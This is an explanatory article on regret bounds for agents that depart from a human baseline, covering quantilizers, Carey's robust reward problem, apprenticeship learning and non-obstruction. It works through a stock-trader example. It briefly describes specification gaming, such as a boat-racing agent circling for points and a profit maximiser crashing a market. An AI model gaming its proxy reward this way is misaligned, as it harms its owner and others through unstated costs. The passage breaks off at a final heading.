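# Regret bounds for policies that deviate from a human baseline policy

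## The problem: doing better than a human when part of the goal is unwritten

A regret bound is a mathematical limit on how much a decision-maker can lose by following one policy when another was available. Most work in decision theory and machine learning measures that loss against the best possible policy. A smaller line of research measures it against a human doing the same job, to determine how far an artificial agent can depart from the human's habits before it risks doing worse than the human. The question arises because people seldom manage to write down everything they want. An agent that copies a person picks up the unwritten part of the goal, but also the person's mediocrity. If it instead pursues only the written part, it may do better than the person on that part and cause great damage elsewhere.

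The standard example comes from Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The abstract of her paper, which MIRI announced in November 2015, describes a system whose task is to win money on the stock market, regardless of whether it accidentally causes a crash. The system is an expected utility maximiser, meaning that it calculates the average score of each available action and takes the one with the highest. It would therefore crash the market if that action scored highest.

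A human trader, by comparison, earns ordinary returns but almost never causes a crash, and nobody had to write down an instruction not to. The owner of the money wants better returns than hers, also without a crash.

### A trader with four options

Suppose the trader has four things she might do with a month's money. The numbers are purely illustrative.

| Action | Human's probability (D) | Proxy reward (U) | Hidden reward (I) | True reward (V) | Stock-picking agent's probability | Density ratio |
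|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy an index fund | 0.50 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Research and pick stocks | 0.40 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Make one large bet | 0.09 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Bet on a fall and set off a crash | 0.01 | 50 | −200 | −150 | 0.01 | 1 |

A policy assigns a probability to each action. The baseline policy, D, is the trader's own policy. The proxy reward, U, is the part of the goal that the owner has written down for the agent, here trading profit. The hidden reward, I, covers whatever else the owner cares about. The agent knows the columns for D and U but never learns the column for I.

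The true reward is the sum of the two, V = U + I. This split assumes nothing about the goal, because I is defined as whatever the owner really wants minus the profit. The set-up comes from Ryan Carey's *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019), where U is the explicit reward, I the implicit reward and V the performance. An "action" can also be much larger than a single trade. For tasks with many steps, Carey treats a whole way of carrying out the task as one action, and U and I as totals over an episode.

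The trader's average profit is 4.0 (0.50 × 2 + 0.40 × 4 + 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 50). Her rare crashes subtract an average of 0.01 × 200 = 2.0 in hidden reward, which leaves a true reward of 2.0. An agent that uses exact imitation, choosing every action with the same probability as she does, also gets 2.0.

The last two columns describe an agent that departs from her a little. It moves 40 percentage points of probability from the index fund to stock picking and keeps her other probabilities unchanged. The density ratio is the agent's probability of an action divided by the human's. For this agent, it is 2 for stock picking and 0.2 for the index fund. A profit maximiser would set off the crash every month, giving that action a ratio of 1 / 0.01 = 100.

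### The adversary, and what the human's record rules out

The agent has to choose a policy without the hidden column. One response is to assign probabilities to the hidden rewards the owner might have and maximise the average. *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment* argues against this. Someone would have to get those probabilities right, and an agent that optimises hard using a mistaken distribution seems about as likely to go wrong as one that optimises a mistaken reward. The essay instead proposes an adversary with limited power to deceive the designer about the true goal. Somebody still has to judge how limited that power is, but this is much less to specify than a full probability distribution over everything a person might care about.

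The designer states a set of admissible hidden rewards, and the agent commits to a policy. The worst case is the reward in that set that hurts the policy most. The adversary picks this reward after seeing the policy but before an action is drawn at random, so it knows the probability of each action but cannot react to the draw. In decision theory, picking the policy with the best worst case is called a maximin rule.

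Pessimism about the unwritten part of the goal is justified even without an adversary, because an agent searching for high proxy reward tends to find actions whose proxy reward overstates their value. Carey recalls a learning agent that was trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game and circled endlessly to hit the same boost, never finishing the race. Simulated creatures that evolved under a reward for walking speed grew large legs and fell over.

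Without some limit the adversary beats every policy, exact imitation included. It can declare that buying an index fund does a million points of unseen harm, and the agent has no evidence to the contrary. Carey accordingly sets aside the case of unlimited hidden rewards, where no strategy can assure good performance, and adds one condition, "k-adequate demonstration". It is the baseline loss bound: the human's own behaviour has an expected hidden reward of at least −k, or in symbols E_D[I] ≥ −k. For the trader, with k = 2, the condition reads

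0.50 × I(index fund) + 0.40 × I(stock picking) + 0.09 × I(large bet) + 0.01 × I(crash) ≥ −2.

Suppose for the moment that hidden rewards can only be zero or negative. The adversary can then choose any hidden losses whose average, weighted by the trader's probability of taking each action, is at most 2. If it puts all the loss on one action, that loss can be as large as 4 for the index fund, 5 for stock picking, about 22 for the large bet, or 200 for the crash. The limit is low for actions the trader takes often, because she would often suffer the loss herself. An action she never takes adds nothing to the average, so its possible loss has no limit.

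The density ratio matters for the same reason. When the adversary puts the whole budget on action a, the loss there is k / D(a). The agent takes that action with probability S(a), so its expected loss is k × S(a) / D(a), which is k times the density ratio. Exact imitation has a ratio of 1 for every action, so its expected loss is k whichever action the adversary chooses.

Carey justifies the condition by arguing that a good teacher may leave things out of the instructions but must then show them in the demonstrations. Carey's forum post *When to use quantilization* gives a more intuitive version: a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures, but ought not to leave out the mistakes that they themselves make often. For example, someone would have noticed a trader who crashed the market every second month. The condition is also weaker than it may seem, because it concerns an average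 and does not guarantee that any particular action is safe. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the difference with a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. An apple picked at random is very likely safe, even if nobody can certify any single apple.

The condition does need a value for k, which describes the column that nobody has written down. That value cannot be inferred from the trader's profits. *Embedded Agency* leaves open how to estimate this expected error and where a trustworthy baseline would come from.

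In some settings, the condition looks doubtful from the start. A reader of Carey's post gave the example of teachers who are paid according to their pupils' test scores, where some teachers teach to the test. A reply in the same thread conceded that nothing guarantees a limit on the "counterfeit performance" in such a population, because all the teachers might be exploiting the scores as far as they can. Human behaviour is informative about the hidden reward only when the humans are not gaming the proxy themselves.

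### Three yardsticks

People use "doing well" in three senses, and a policy can do well in one sense but not in another. The table below applies all three to exact imitation, the stock-picking agent and the profit maximiser. The two regret columns assume that the hidden rewards in the first table are the true ones. In the last column, the adversary chooses the hidden rewards, which can only be losses, and k = 2.

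| Policy | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | Regret against the best policy | Regret against the human | Absolute guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact imitation | 4.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Stock-picking agent | 4.8 | 2.8 | 7.2 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Profit maximiser | 50 | −150 | 160 | 152 | −150 |

In learning theory, regret is usually measured against the best possible policy. Someone who could read the hidden column would make the large bet every month and collect 10, so the trader's regret is 10 − 2 = 8. This measure suits an agent that can try things and learn from the results, but it leads to perverse choices in a single decision with a hidden column. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the crash does the damage in the table or none. If the crash is harmless, the best policy is to cause it and collect 50, and doing anything else forfeits at least 40 a month. If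 it is harmful, the best policy earns 10 and every crash forfeits 160. No policy can keep its regret below 32 in both cases, and the one that achieves 32 crashes the market with probability 0.2. An agent that minimised its worst-case regret against the best policy would therefore crash the market far more often than the trader does, to limit its regret in case the crash is harmless.

Regret against the human baseline is the baseline's expected true reward minus the agent's, so negative regret means the agent does better. With the hidden rewards in the first table, the stock-picking agent beats the trader by 0.8, which is a regret of −0.8. But an adversary who sees the agent's policy would choose different hidden rewards. It would leave the crash alone and use its budget on stock picking, where the density ratio is highest, so that each round of stock picking carries a hidden loss of 5. The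 trader's true reward is still 2.0, but the agent's falls to 4.8 − 0.80 × 5 = 0.8, and its regret becomes +1.2. The agent therefore improves on the trader under the first table's hidden rewards, but it isn't guaranteed to do so under others.

The absolute guarantee is a policy's lowest expected true reward over all admissible hidden rewards, with no comparison to another policy. At k = 2, exact imitation has the better guarantee, 4.0 − 2 = 2.0. The ranking depends on how good the human's record is. The stock-picking agent's guarantee is 4.8 − 2k and imitation's is 4.0 − k, so the two are equal at k = 0.8. If the owner could justify k = 0.5, the agent's guarantee would be better, at 3.8 against 3.5. Whether to copy the trader or depart from her can therefore depend on k, which neither the agent nor the owner can observe directly.

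In this example, the absolute guarantee and worst-case regret against the human lead to the same decision about whether to depart, but they can lead to different decisions if hidden rewards can be positive. Suppose an action's hidden loss could be at most 1 but its hidden gain had no upper limit. The profit maximiser would then guarantee the owner at least 50 − 1 = 49, but it would not guarantee a result as good as the trader's. The adversary could attach an enormous hidden gain to index funds, which the trader buys half the time and the maximiser never buys, so the maximiser's regret against her could be arbitrarily large.

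### From "limited optimization" to the robust reward problem

The earliest post by Taylor on GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* page, an index of forum posts on the subject, is dated 28 September 2015. The paper *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* followed, and AAAI lists it among the papers from the *AI, Ethics, and Society* workshop at its 2016 conference on artificial intelligence. Another post, in January 2016, connected the idea to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target.

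"Limited optimization" meant doing well without pushing the score as high as it will go. MIRI presents the proposal as a formal version of satisficing, the older idea of accepting any action that clears some threshold. A threshold alone gives weak protection. If the owner of the money asks for a profit of at least 5, both the large bet and the crash qualify. Taylor also weighted actions by how likely a human is to take them, so that the agent, which she called a quantilizer, draws at random from the best-scoring fraction of human behaviour.

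Taylor's original analysis assumed that the hidden reward could only be a cost. Carey's contribution in 2019 was to make that assumption one option among several. A "robust reward problem" has four ingredients: a set of actions, a proxy reward U, a set of possible hidden rewards, and a baseline policy D taken from human demonstrations. The agent looks for the policy S that solves

max over S, min over I, of E_S[U + I],

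where I ranges over every hidden reward in the set that satisfies E_D[I] ≥ −k. The inner minimum is the absolute guarantee of S, and the problem asks for the policy whose guarantee is highest.

In this formulation, whether copying, optimising or something in between is best depends on the set of admissible hidden rewards. When hidden rewards are unbounded in both directions, exact imitation is the only policy with any guarantee. Carey's objective throughout is the absolute guarantee. Whether a single policy is sure to match or beat the human under every admissible hidden reward is a separate question with its own test.

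## A general test for whether a guaranteed improvement exists

Carey's objective scores a policy by its own worst case. To find out whether a policy is sure to beat the human, the agent and the adversary have to play for a different score, namely the agent's lead over the human under the same true reward. The agent picks a policy S. The adversary sees it and picks a true reward V from the admissible set, and the agent scores

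E_S[V] − E_D[V],

which is the negative of its regret against the baseline. The value of this game is the largest lead the agent can be sure of:

v* = max over S, min over V, of (E_S[V] − E_D[V]).

The admissible set contains every true reward the owner might have, given what she has written down and anything else the agent knows about her. If she has supplied a proxy reward, each reward in the set is the proxy plus an admissible hidden reward.

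The value is never negative, because the agent can play S = D and score zero whatever the adversary does. It is positive exactly when no admissible reward makes the baseline optimal. The agent can therefore guarantee an improvement only if its information rules out that the human is already doing as well as possible.

### Why the test works

The result holds when the number of actions is finite and the set of rewards is convex and compact. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members, and a compact set is bounded and includes its boundary.

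The proof borrows von Neumann's minimax theorem. In a game whose score is linear in each player's choice, as this one is, the order of play does not affect the value. So let the adversary move first:

v* = min over V, max over S, of (E_S[V] − E_D[V]).

For a fixed V, the agent does best by taking the action with the highest reward. Its lead over the human is then the highest reward minus E_D[V], which is the human's regret against the best policy. This regret is zero if the human only takes actions that are best under V, and positive otherwise. The adversary chooses the admissible V that minimizes it. If some admissible V makes the human optimal, v* = 0. Otherwise v* > 0, because regret is continuous in V and the admissible set is compact, so some admissible V attains the minimum.

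The proof also shows that the largest improvement over the human that the agent can guarantee equals the smallest regret the human could have against the best policy.

That last step can fail without compactness. If the human always picks b, which is worth 0, and a is worth a positive amount that could be arbitrarily small, then b is never optimal, but no fixed improvement is guaranteed. Assuming convexity doesn't reduce the agent's guaranteed improvement, because its improvement over the human under an average of two rewards lies between its improvements under each. But applying the test to a short list of possible rewards requires checking their averages too.

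Syed and Schapire published this game in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007) for an agent that learns by watching an expert, and used the same change in the order of play to show that the game's value cannot be negative. Game theorists know the full equivalence as the result that an action is justifiable if and only if it is undominated (Battigalli, *Justifiability and Dominance*, 2026). An action is justifiable if it is a best reply to at least one probabilistic conjecture about the other players, and undominated if no mixed action does strictly better whatever they do. Here, the conjecture corresponds to a weighted average of possible rewards, and the action to the human's baseline.

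### Three actions and two possible rewards

Suppose the human picks a and b equally often and never picks c. The agent knows that one of two reward functions is correct, and both give c the value x.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human's probability (D) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| First possible reward | 1 | 0 | x |
| Second possible reward | 0 | 1 | x |

The human gets 0.5 under either reward. If x = 0.8, an agent that always picks c gets 0.8 under either, a guaranteed improvement of 0.3. The human never picks c, so the density ratio is infinite. The stock trader's record put no limit on the hidden loss of such an action, but here the hidden loss is limited because both rewards give c the same value.

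Now let x = 0.4. The human isn't optimal under either reward, since always picking the better of a and b would double her score. But no policy is sure to beat her, because her even split between a and b is optimal under the average of the two rewards, (0.5, 0.5, 0.4). Checking departures from her policy directly confirms this. Moving some probability from b to a gains under the first reward and loses just as much under the second. Moving probability to c, half from each of the others, loses 0.1 per unit under both. Any other departure combines such moves and loses under at least one of the rewards. The human may be splitting her choices out of habit, but the split is also the best hedge for someone who doesn't know which reward is right.

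The agent may need to randomise to guarantee a gain. If x is still 0.4 but the human always picks c, then always picking a could lose 0.4, and so could always picking b. Tossing a fair coin between a and b yields 0.5 on average under both rewards, a guaranteed average gain of 0.1. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) gives a similar example in which the consequences of actions are uncertain and only a randomised policy guarantees any gain.

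### The trader again

The stock-picking agent's guarantee falls below the trader's once k, the limit on her expected hidden loss, exceeds 0.8. Some other departure from the trader's policy might still be safe at k = 2, and the test determines whether any such departure exists.

No policy is guaranteed to beat the trader. She uses all four of her options, so she is optimal only if all four are equally good. Each would be worth exactly 2 if the hidden losses were 0 on the index fund, 2 on stock picking, 8 on the large bet and 48 on the crash. Weighted by her probabilities, these losses average 0.8 + 0.72 + 0.48 = 2.0, which is just within the limit. Her record is therefore consistent with her being optimal.

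For any k below 2, the agent can guarantee an improvement. The index fund is worth at most 2, so the adversary can make the options equal only by bringing the other three down to 2 or less, which takes an average loss of at least 2. At k = 1.5, the adversary's best choice is losses of 0, 1, 7 and 47, which leave the index fund worth 2 and each other option worth 3. The trader then averages 2.5 and the best policy gets 3, so the agent can guarantee an improvement of 0.5 by never buying the index fund and doubling each of the trader's other probabilities. At the same k, the stock-picking agent could fall 0.7 behind the trader, so the failure of one departure is weak evidence that no departure works.

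### Learning from an expert without knowing the signs

Research on apprenticeship learning, in which an agent learns a task by watching an expert, has examples of both outcomes of the test. A reward for driving well is hard to write down, but *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the designer can list the features that matter, such as whether the car has just hit another one or is in the middle lane. It also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights. A policy's value then depends only on its feature totals, which are the expected amounts of each feature over time, with later steps counting for less.

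Abbeel and Ng's algorithm searches for a policy whose feature totals are close to the expert's. Each round, it computes the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then finds the best policy for those weights. Once the margin is at most ε, some mixture of the policies has feature totals within ε of the expert's. Since Abbeel and Ng require the absolute values of the weights to sum to at most 1, the mixture's true reward is also within ε of the expert's, even if the algorithm never recovers the true weights and the expert isn't optimal.

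Syed and Schapire point out that the bound is two-sided, so the apprentice does almost as well as the expert "but also almost as badly". This is because Abbeel and Ng allow each weight to be positive or negative, so if a reward V is admissible, −V is too. A policy that outperforms the expert by 3 under V underperforms by 3 under −V, so no algorithm can produce a policy that is guaranteed to outperform the expert.

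The test gives the same result. The average of V and −V is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. The value is therefore always zero when uncertainty is symmetric between a reward and its negative.

This argument concerns the whole true reward. If the designer has supplied a proxy and only the hidden part of the reward is symmetric, the average reward is the proxy, and the expert may be far from optimal under the proxy. Suppose the trader's hidden reward for each action could be anything between −0.5 and 0.5. Stock picking would then be worth at least 3.5 and the index fund at most 2.5, so moving probability from the fund to stock picking would guarantee an improvement.

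Matching feature totals is also a looser requirement than exact imitation. Two drivers can take quite different actions and still have the same totals, and they then earn the same reward under every admissible set of weights. An apprentice can therefore depart from the expert's actions without risking a lower reward, as long as the totals stay the same.

### What knowing the signs adds

Syed and Schapire change one assumption by supposing that the designer knows whether each feature is good or bad. They define the features so that more of each is always better, which makes the weights non-negative, and the weights add up to 1. The adversary does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the apprentice compares worst with the expert. The value of the game is therefore the largest margin over the expert that a policy can have on its worst feature, and it is positive exactly when some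 policy beats the expert on every feature.

Their algorithm starts with equal weights and finds the best policy for them. It then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worst relative to the expert, and repeats. The apprentice draws one policy at random from those found along the way and follows it throughout. Given enough rounds and enough demonstrations, with high probability,

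E_S[V] ≥ E_D[V] + v* − ε.

The lower bound on the apprentice's performance is at least as strong as Abbeel and Ng's, and there is no longer an upper bound that keeps the apprentice close to the expert's performance.

Syed and Schapire tested both methods in a simulated car on a three-lane highway. The features gave credit for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and driving fast. One expert drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions. Another drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

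| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Times off the road per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method, watching the fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method, watching the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method, watching the bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method, watching the bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
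| Syed and Schapire's method, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The bad expert is easy to beat on all three features, so the guaranteed improvement is positive. For the fast expert, the value of the game is zero, because driving at top speed is optimal under an admissible reward that counts only speed. The apprentice nevertheless had fewer than half as many collisions at the same speed, so it does better than the expert under any reward that gives some weight to collisions and equally well under one that counts only speed. A value of zero therefore means that no policy is certain to improve on the expert under every admissible reward, but there can still be a departure that does no worse under any of them and may well do better.

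The last row shows a version of the method that drops the expert from the score and maximises the absolute guarantee. The resulting policy drives as fast as it can without risking a collision, which is sensible when there is no expert to compare it with. But it drives more slowly than the fast expert, and would do worse than that expert if speed were all that mattered. *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018) also uses this absolute form, so it guarantees a minimum reward rather than an improvement over the expert.

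The benefit of knowing the signs depends on the designer getting them right. Syed and Schapire recommend including both a feature and its negative when the designer is unsure of its sign. Doing this for every feature restores the symmetry, forces the value to zero and makes the apprentice mimic the expert.

A missing feature is harder to guard against. If no weighting of the listed features can match the true reward, the error ε includes a term equal to 2/(1 − γ) times the largest mismatch in any one state, where γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step relative to the one before. At γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 200, so a small omission can cancel the whole guaranteed gain. The guarantee therefore requires a nearly complete list of what the human cares about, which is hard for an owner with an unwritten goal to provide.

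Certainty about the signs is also a strong requirement, and some researchers have relaxed it. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, object that planning for the worst admissible reward tends to produce overly cautious policies. They give the agent a probability distribution over rewards, which can be inferred from demonstrations, and let the designer choose a balance between the average outcome and the average over the worst few per cent of rewards. One version scores each policy by its lead over the expert. In the follow-up paper, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), the agent imitates the demonstrator where it is unsure of the weights and tries to outdo the demonstrator where it is confident that a state is good or bad. The signs play the same role here, but the agent needs to know them only with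 high probability. The method therefore depends on the probabilities being right.

### The same demand over a set of goals

Alex Turner's "non-obstruction" applies a similar standard to the decision to switch on an AI system. The system is non-obstructive for a set of goals if, for every goal in the set, turning it on leaves the human at least as able to achieve that goal as leaving it off. In the game version, an adversary picks a goal from the set, and the system's score is how much turning it on changes the human's ability to achieve that goal. The system passes if its worst score is not negative.

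Turner's baseline is different, however, because he imagines a person who would act differently for each goal, with or without the system, whereas in the game against D the human's behaviour is a fixed distribution and only the reward varies. A system that helps with one goal and then lets the human take over can pass the test for many goals, because the human adapts to each one, but a system that fixes the outcome in advance has to suit every goal by itself. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, formally analyse non-obstruction alongside shutdown instructability, which they define to capture whether an agent follows its overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer.

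### Three claims about departing from the human

People who warn against departing from human behaviour may mean that nothing is guaranteed to beat imitation, that every departure risks some loss, or that every departure risks unlimited loss. Each claim is stronger than the last. The a, b and c example, again with a human who splits her choices evenly between a and b, shows how the claims differ.

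| Admissible rewards | Largest guaranteed improvement | What departures risk |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0.8 | 0.3 | Always picking c gains under both rewards |
| x = 0.5 | 0 | Always picking c risks nothing and gains nothing |
| x = 0.4 | 0 | Every departure risks a loss, of at most 0.5 |
| x = 0.4, with both rewards multiplied by any positive number | 0 | Every departure risks an unlimited loss |

A value of zero establishes only the first claim. At x = 0.5, an agent that prefers c for another reason, perhaps because it is easier to carry out, can pick it without any risk to the owner. At x = 0.4 the second claim holds too, but an owner might reasonably accept the risk of always picking a if she thinks the first reward is much more likely than the second, since she would lose at most 0.5.

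The third claim depends on the scale of the rewards. A departure that loses 0.1 under one reward loses 100 under a reward a thousand times larger, so if rewards can be arbitrarily large, a departure that risks any loss also risks unlimited loss. Carey's result about exact imitation, for hidden rewards unbounded in both directions, is a claim of this kind.

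## When exact imitation is the only policy with a bound

Suppose any action might do unlimited unseen harm or good, and the owner knows nothing about the hidden reward except the baseline loss bound. Exact imitation then has a guarantee (Carey's Theorem 9), and no other policy does (Theorem 10).

Theorem 9 takes one line to prove. Exact imitation means S = D, so the agent's expected true reward is

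E_D[U + I] = E_D[U] + E_D[I] ≥ E_D[U] − k.

The adversary can hold the agent to exactly this minimum by attaching a hidden loss of k to every action.

### A difference of one percentage point

The smallest example of Theorem 10 has two actions. The human picks each half the time, and the agent picks the first 51% of the time and the second 49%. The adversary gives the first action a hidden reward of −M and the second +M.

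The human's expected hidden reward is 0.50 × (−M) + 0.50 × M = 0, so this choice satisfies the baseline loss bound for every k, including k = 0. The agent's expected hidden reward is 0.51 × (−M) + 0.49 × M = −0.02M. The adversary can pick any M, so the agent's loss has no limit.

The agent presumably had a reason to depart. Suppose the first action has a proxy reward 10 points higher than the second. The extra percentage point then raises the expected proxy reward by 0.1, and any M above 5 more than cancels that gain.

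If hidden rewards could only be losses, the same agent's expected hidden loss could be at most 1.02k, compared with k for the human, because its highest density ratio is 1.02. Hidden gains change this because they can cancel hidden losses in the human's average. For example, if the human takes the first action half the time, a hidden loss of a million on that action alone would give her an average loss of 500,000, but a hidden gain of a million on the other action would bring her average to zero.

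### The proof for every other departure

Both policies' probabilities add up to 1, so if they differ, the agent takes some action more often than the human and some other action less often. Call these a⁺ and a⁻. For any positive number t, the adversary sets

I(a⁺) = −t / D(a⁺), I(a⁻) = t / D(a⁻), and I = 0 for everything else.

Weighted by the human's probabilities, the two terms are −t and t, which cancel. Weighted by the agent's, they come to

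E_S[I] = t × (S(a⁻)/D(a⁻) − S(a⁺)/D(a⁺)).

The expression in brackets is a density ratio below 1 minus a density ratio above 1, so it is negative. The adversary can therefore make the agent's expected true reward arbitrarily low by raising t.

Carey's proof has a small gap because its formula divides by D(a⁺), which is zero if the human never takes a⁺. Theorem 6b, an earlier result in the same paper, covers that case. The adversary assigns an arbitrarily large loss to a⁺ and zero loss to every other action, so the human's average loss is zero.

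The proof does not depend on the size of k. Showing that the human's average hidden reward was exactly zero would not help the owner, because the adversary's choice already has that average. The agent's reason for departing from D does not matter either. Carey reports that published methods for combining imitation with optimisation all maximise some weighted sum of the two, and Theorem 10 applies to any such method unless it reproduces D exactly.

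Under the general test, the largest guaranteed improvement is zero because one admissible hidden reward makes all the human's options equally good.

### A limit on losses but not on gains

Now suppose that no action can have a hidden loss above c, while hidden gains remain unlimited. Every policy then has some absolute guarantee, and Carey's Theorem 7 gives the guarantees for two policies. The action with the highest proxy reward is worth at least max U − c, and exact imitation is worth at least E_D[U] − k.

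Theorem 8 concerns everything in between. The proof starts from the action that the agent neglects most, the one with the lowest density ratio among those the human takes. Call this ratio λ. It is at most 1, and the agent's policy splits into two parts:

S = λD + (1 − λ)S′.

With probability λ the agent behaves exactly like the human, and otherwise it follows a second policy S′, which never takes the neglected action. The adversary puts the full loss c on every action except the neglected one. It gives that one whatever hidden reward brings the human's average to exactly −k. The part of the agent that copies the human therefore loses k on average, and the other part loses c:

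guarantee of S = λ(E_D[U] − k) + (1 − λ)(E_S′[U] − c).

No admissible hidden reward can give a worse result than this, since the human's average is never below −k and no single loss exceeds c. For a given λ, the agent does best if S′ always takes the action with the highest proxy reward. The agent's guarantee is then a weighted average of the imitator's and the optimiser's, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. The owner should therefore choose either pure imitation or pure optimisation.

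Theorem 8 as printed claims more than its proof establishes. It says that for any policy, some admissible hidden reward keeps performance at or below both figures. The proof ends by asserting that a weighted average of two numbers "cannot be greater than either", which is false unless the numbers are equal. Theorem 7 gives a counterexample to the printed claim: when max U − c is the larger figure, the optimiser is certain to get at least that much, which is more than the imitator's figure. The proof shows only that no policy can guarantee more than the larger figure. Carey's conclusion about which policies to use still holds, because it needs only this weaker result.

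The construction also assumes that k is no greater than c, since otherwise the neglected action would need a loss above the limit. If k is greater than c, the baseline loss bound adds no information, because no policy's average loss can exceed c. The worst case is then a loss of c on everything, and pure optimisation has the best guarantee.

When k is at most c, optimising is better than exact imitation if the additional hidden loss it risks, c − k, is smaller than the additional proxy reward it earns, max U − E_D[U]. The trader's most profitable action scores 50 and her average is 4, a difference of 46. With k = 2, the owner should prefer the profit maximiser if no action can do more than 48 points of hidden harm, and the imitator if some action might.

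### Why the two yardsticks disagree

The same assumption gives a different answer when we measure regret against the human, because the adversary can put a hidden gain on an action a⁻ that the agent takes less often than the human does. If the gain is M, the human's lead grows by M × (D(a⁻) − S(a⁻)).

The table below applies both measures to the trader, with k = 2 and losses of at most 40. The third policy tosses a fair coin each month to decide whether to imitate her or maximise profit. In the regret columns, the only hidden reward is a gain on the index fund, which she buys half the time.

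| Policy | Absolute guarantee | Regret if the hidden gain is 1,000 | Regret if the hidden gain is 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact imitation | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Stock-picking agent | −27.6 | 399.2 | 399,999.2 |
| Coin toss | 6 | 227 | 249,977 |
| Profit maximiser | 10 | 454 | 499,954 |

The profit maximiser is the best policy of all by the absolute guarantee, but the worst of the four here by worst-case regret. Imitation is the only one whose worst-case regret is bounded. The stock-picking agent does badly by both measures. It buys the index fund a fifth as often as the trader does, so λ = 0.2, and four-fifths of its behaviour is exposed to the full loss of 40 without earning the 50 that the maximiser gets in return.

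The right measure depends on what the owner could lose. If she is starting a new business and needs to avoid ruin, a missed windfall leaves her no poorer, so the absolute guarantee seems the better measure. If the agent would replace someone already doing the job, she already has that person's results and could lose them. For example, the trader's regular purchases may keep a valuable client loyal without anyone noticing. If the agent stopped making them, the owner would lose that client, and only regret against the baseline measures that loss.

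### Are hidden rewards really unlimited?

Theorem 10 describes a real danger only if hidden rewards can be enormous in both directions. Carey argues in *When to use quantilization* that they can be when the task is fully general and autonomous. The actions of people and AI systems may bring astronomical benefits or harms, so it is unrealistic to assume a limit on hidden losses, or on both hidden gains and losses. Even the actions a human demonstrates could have complicated effects far into the future.

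Carey credits this last point to Taylor, who had written about "butterfly effects". An ordinary action, such as placing an order at ten o'clock instead of a minute later, may eventually turn out very well or very badly. For a person who can't tell which, the good and bad cases roughly cancel. An agent that departs from that person's habits could keep most of the harm while losing much of the benefit that used to offset it. The 51/49 example has this structure, with M standing for the distant consequences. According to MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper, the situations in which quantilizers behave poorly include those where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

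However, small measurement errors in a chaotic system grow until prediction fails, so even a very capable agent may be unable to tell which order placed at which minute leads to disaster. The hidden reward of an action is an expected value. If nobody can connect the timing of an order to its distant effects, both times have about the same expected hidden reward, and choosing one slightly more often does no expected harm. Butterfly effects therefore support Carey's assumption mainly for agents that can foresee such effects better than people can, or whose proxy reward happens to favour the harmful side. An owner who doesn't know whether either condition holds can't rule the assumption out, but she has less reason to treat it as the normal case.

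If Carey is right about general tasks, imitation is the only policy with a guarantee. He finds some consolation in the fact that projects such as brain emulation, or "factored cognition", which splits a hard problem into small pieces of human-like reasoning, could still go ahead. Their drawback, he thinks, is that the resulting superintelligence would think faster than people but no better.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes the same trade-off in terms of what an objective scores. Imitation scores an agent's actions, whereas a "consequentialist" objective scores only the outcome. Nobody knows how to cure cancer, so a designer can't demonstrate a cure for an agent to imitate, but can reward the agent for finding one.

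Theorem 9 is a little less reassuring than it sounds, because it applies only to behaviour that matches D as a whole. If a system combines a million imitated hours of reasoning into one plan, that plan may be one that no human would have produced, and a loss bound for one person's hour of work doesn't by itself cover it.

One way to avoid unlimited regret is to assume that true reward is bounded. Marklund and colleagues, for example, assume that every outcome is worth between −1 and 1 to the designer. Two actions can then differ in value by at most 2. The 51/49 agent moves one percentage point of probability from one action to another, so its regret is at most 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. Whether 0.02 is small depends on what the ends of the scale represent. If they are the best and worst futures open to humanity, a regret of 0.02 is as bad as a 1% chance of getting the worst instead of the best, and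 the value of a month of good trading would be tiny by comparison.

Large departures are not safe on a bounded scale either. Marklund and colleagues give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent produces catastrophic results by maximising almost any fixed proxy for outcomes, even though no outcome is worth less than −1. The designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what she wants to avoid this through a better proxy. Simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions.

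The other option is to give the agent a narrower task. MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper mentions a version in which the agent needs to have a low impact only within a restricted domain. Carey thinks treating hidden rewards purely as losses might be reasonable for some tasks, but only under several conditions. One is that the agent must not reduce the frequency of huge, unseen benefits, which is the danger shown in the regret columns of the table. He leaves open whether any important task meets all the conditions.

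This is easier to believe for a narrow task. It is hard to see how a program that sorts invoices could miss an astronomical hidden gain by sorting them in a slightly different order. The owner of a company run by an agent would have much more trouble ruling out such a loss.

### No learned imitator is exact

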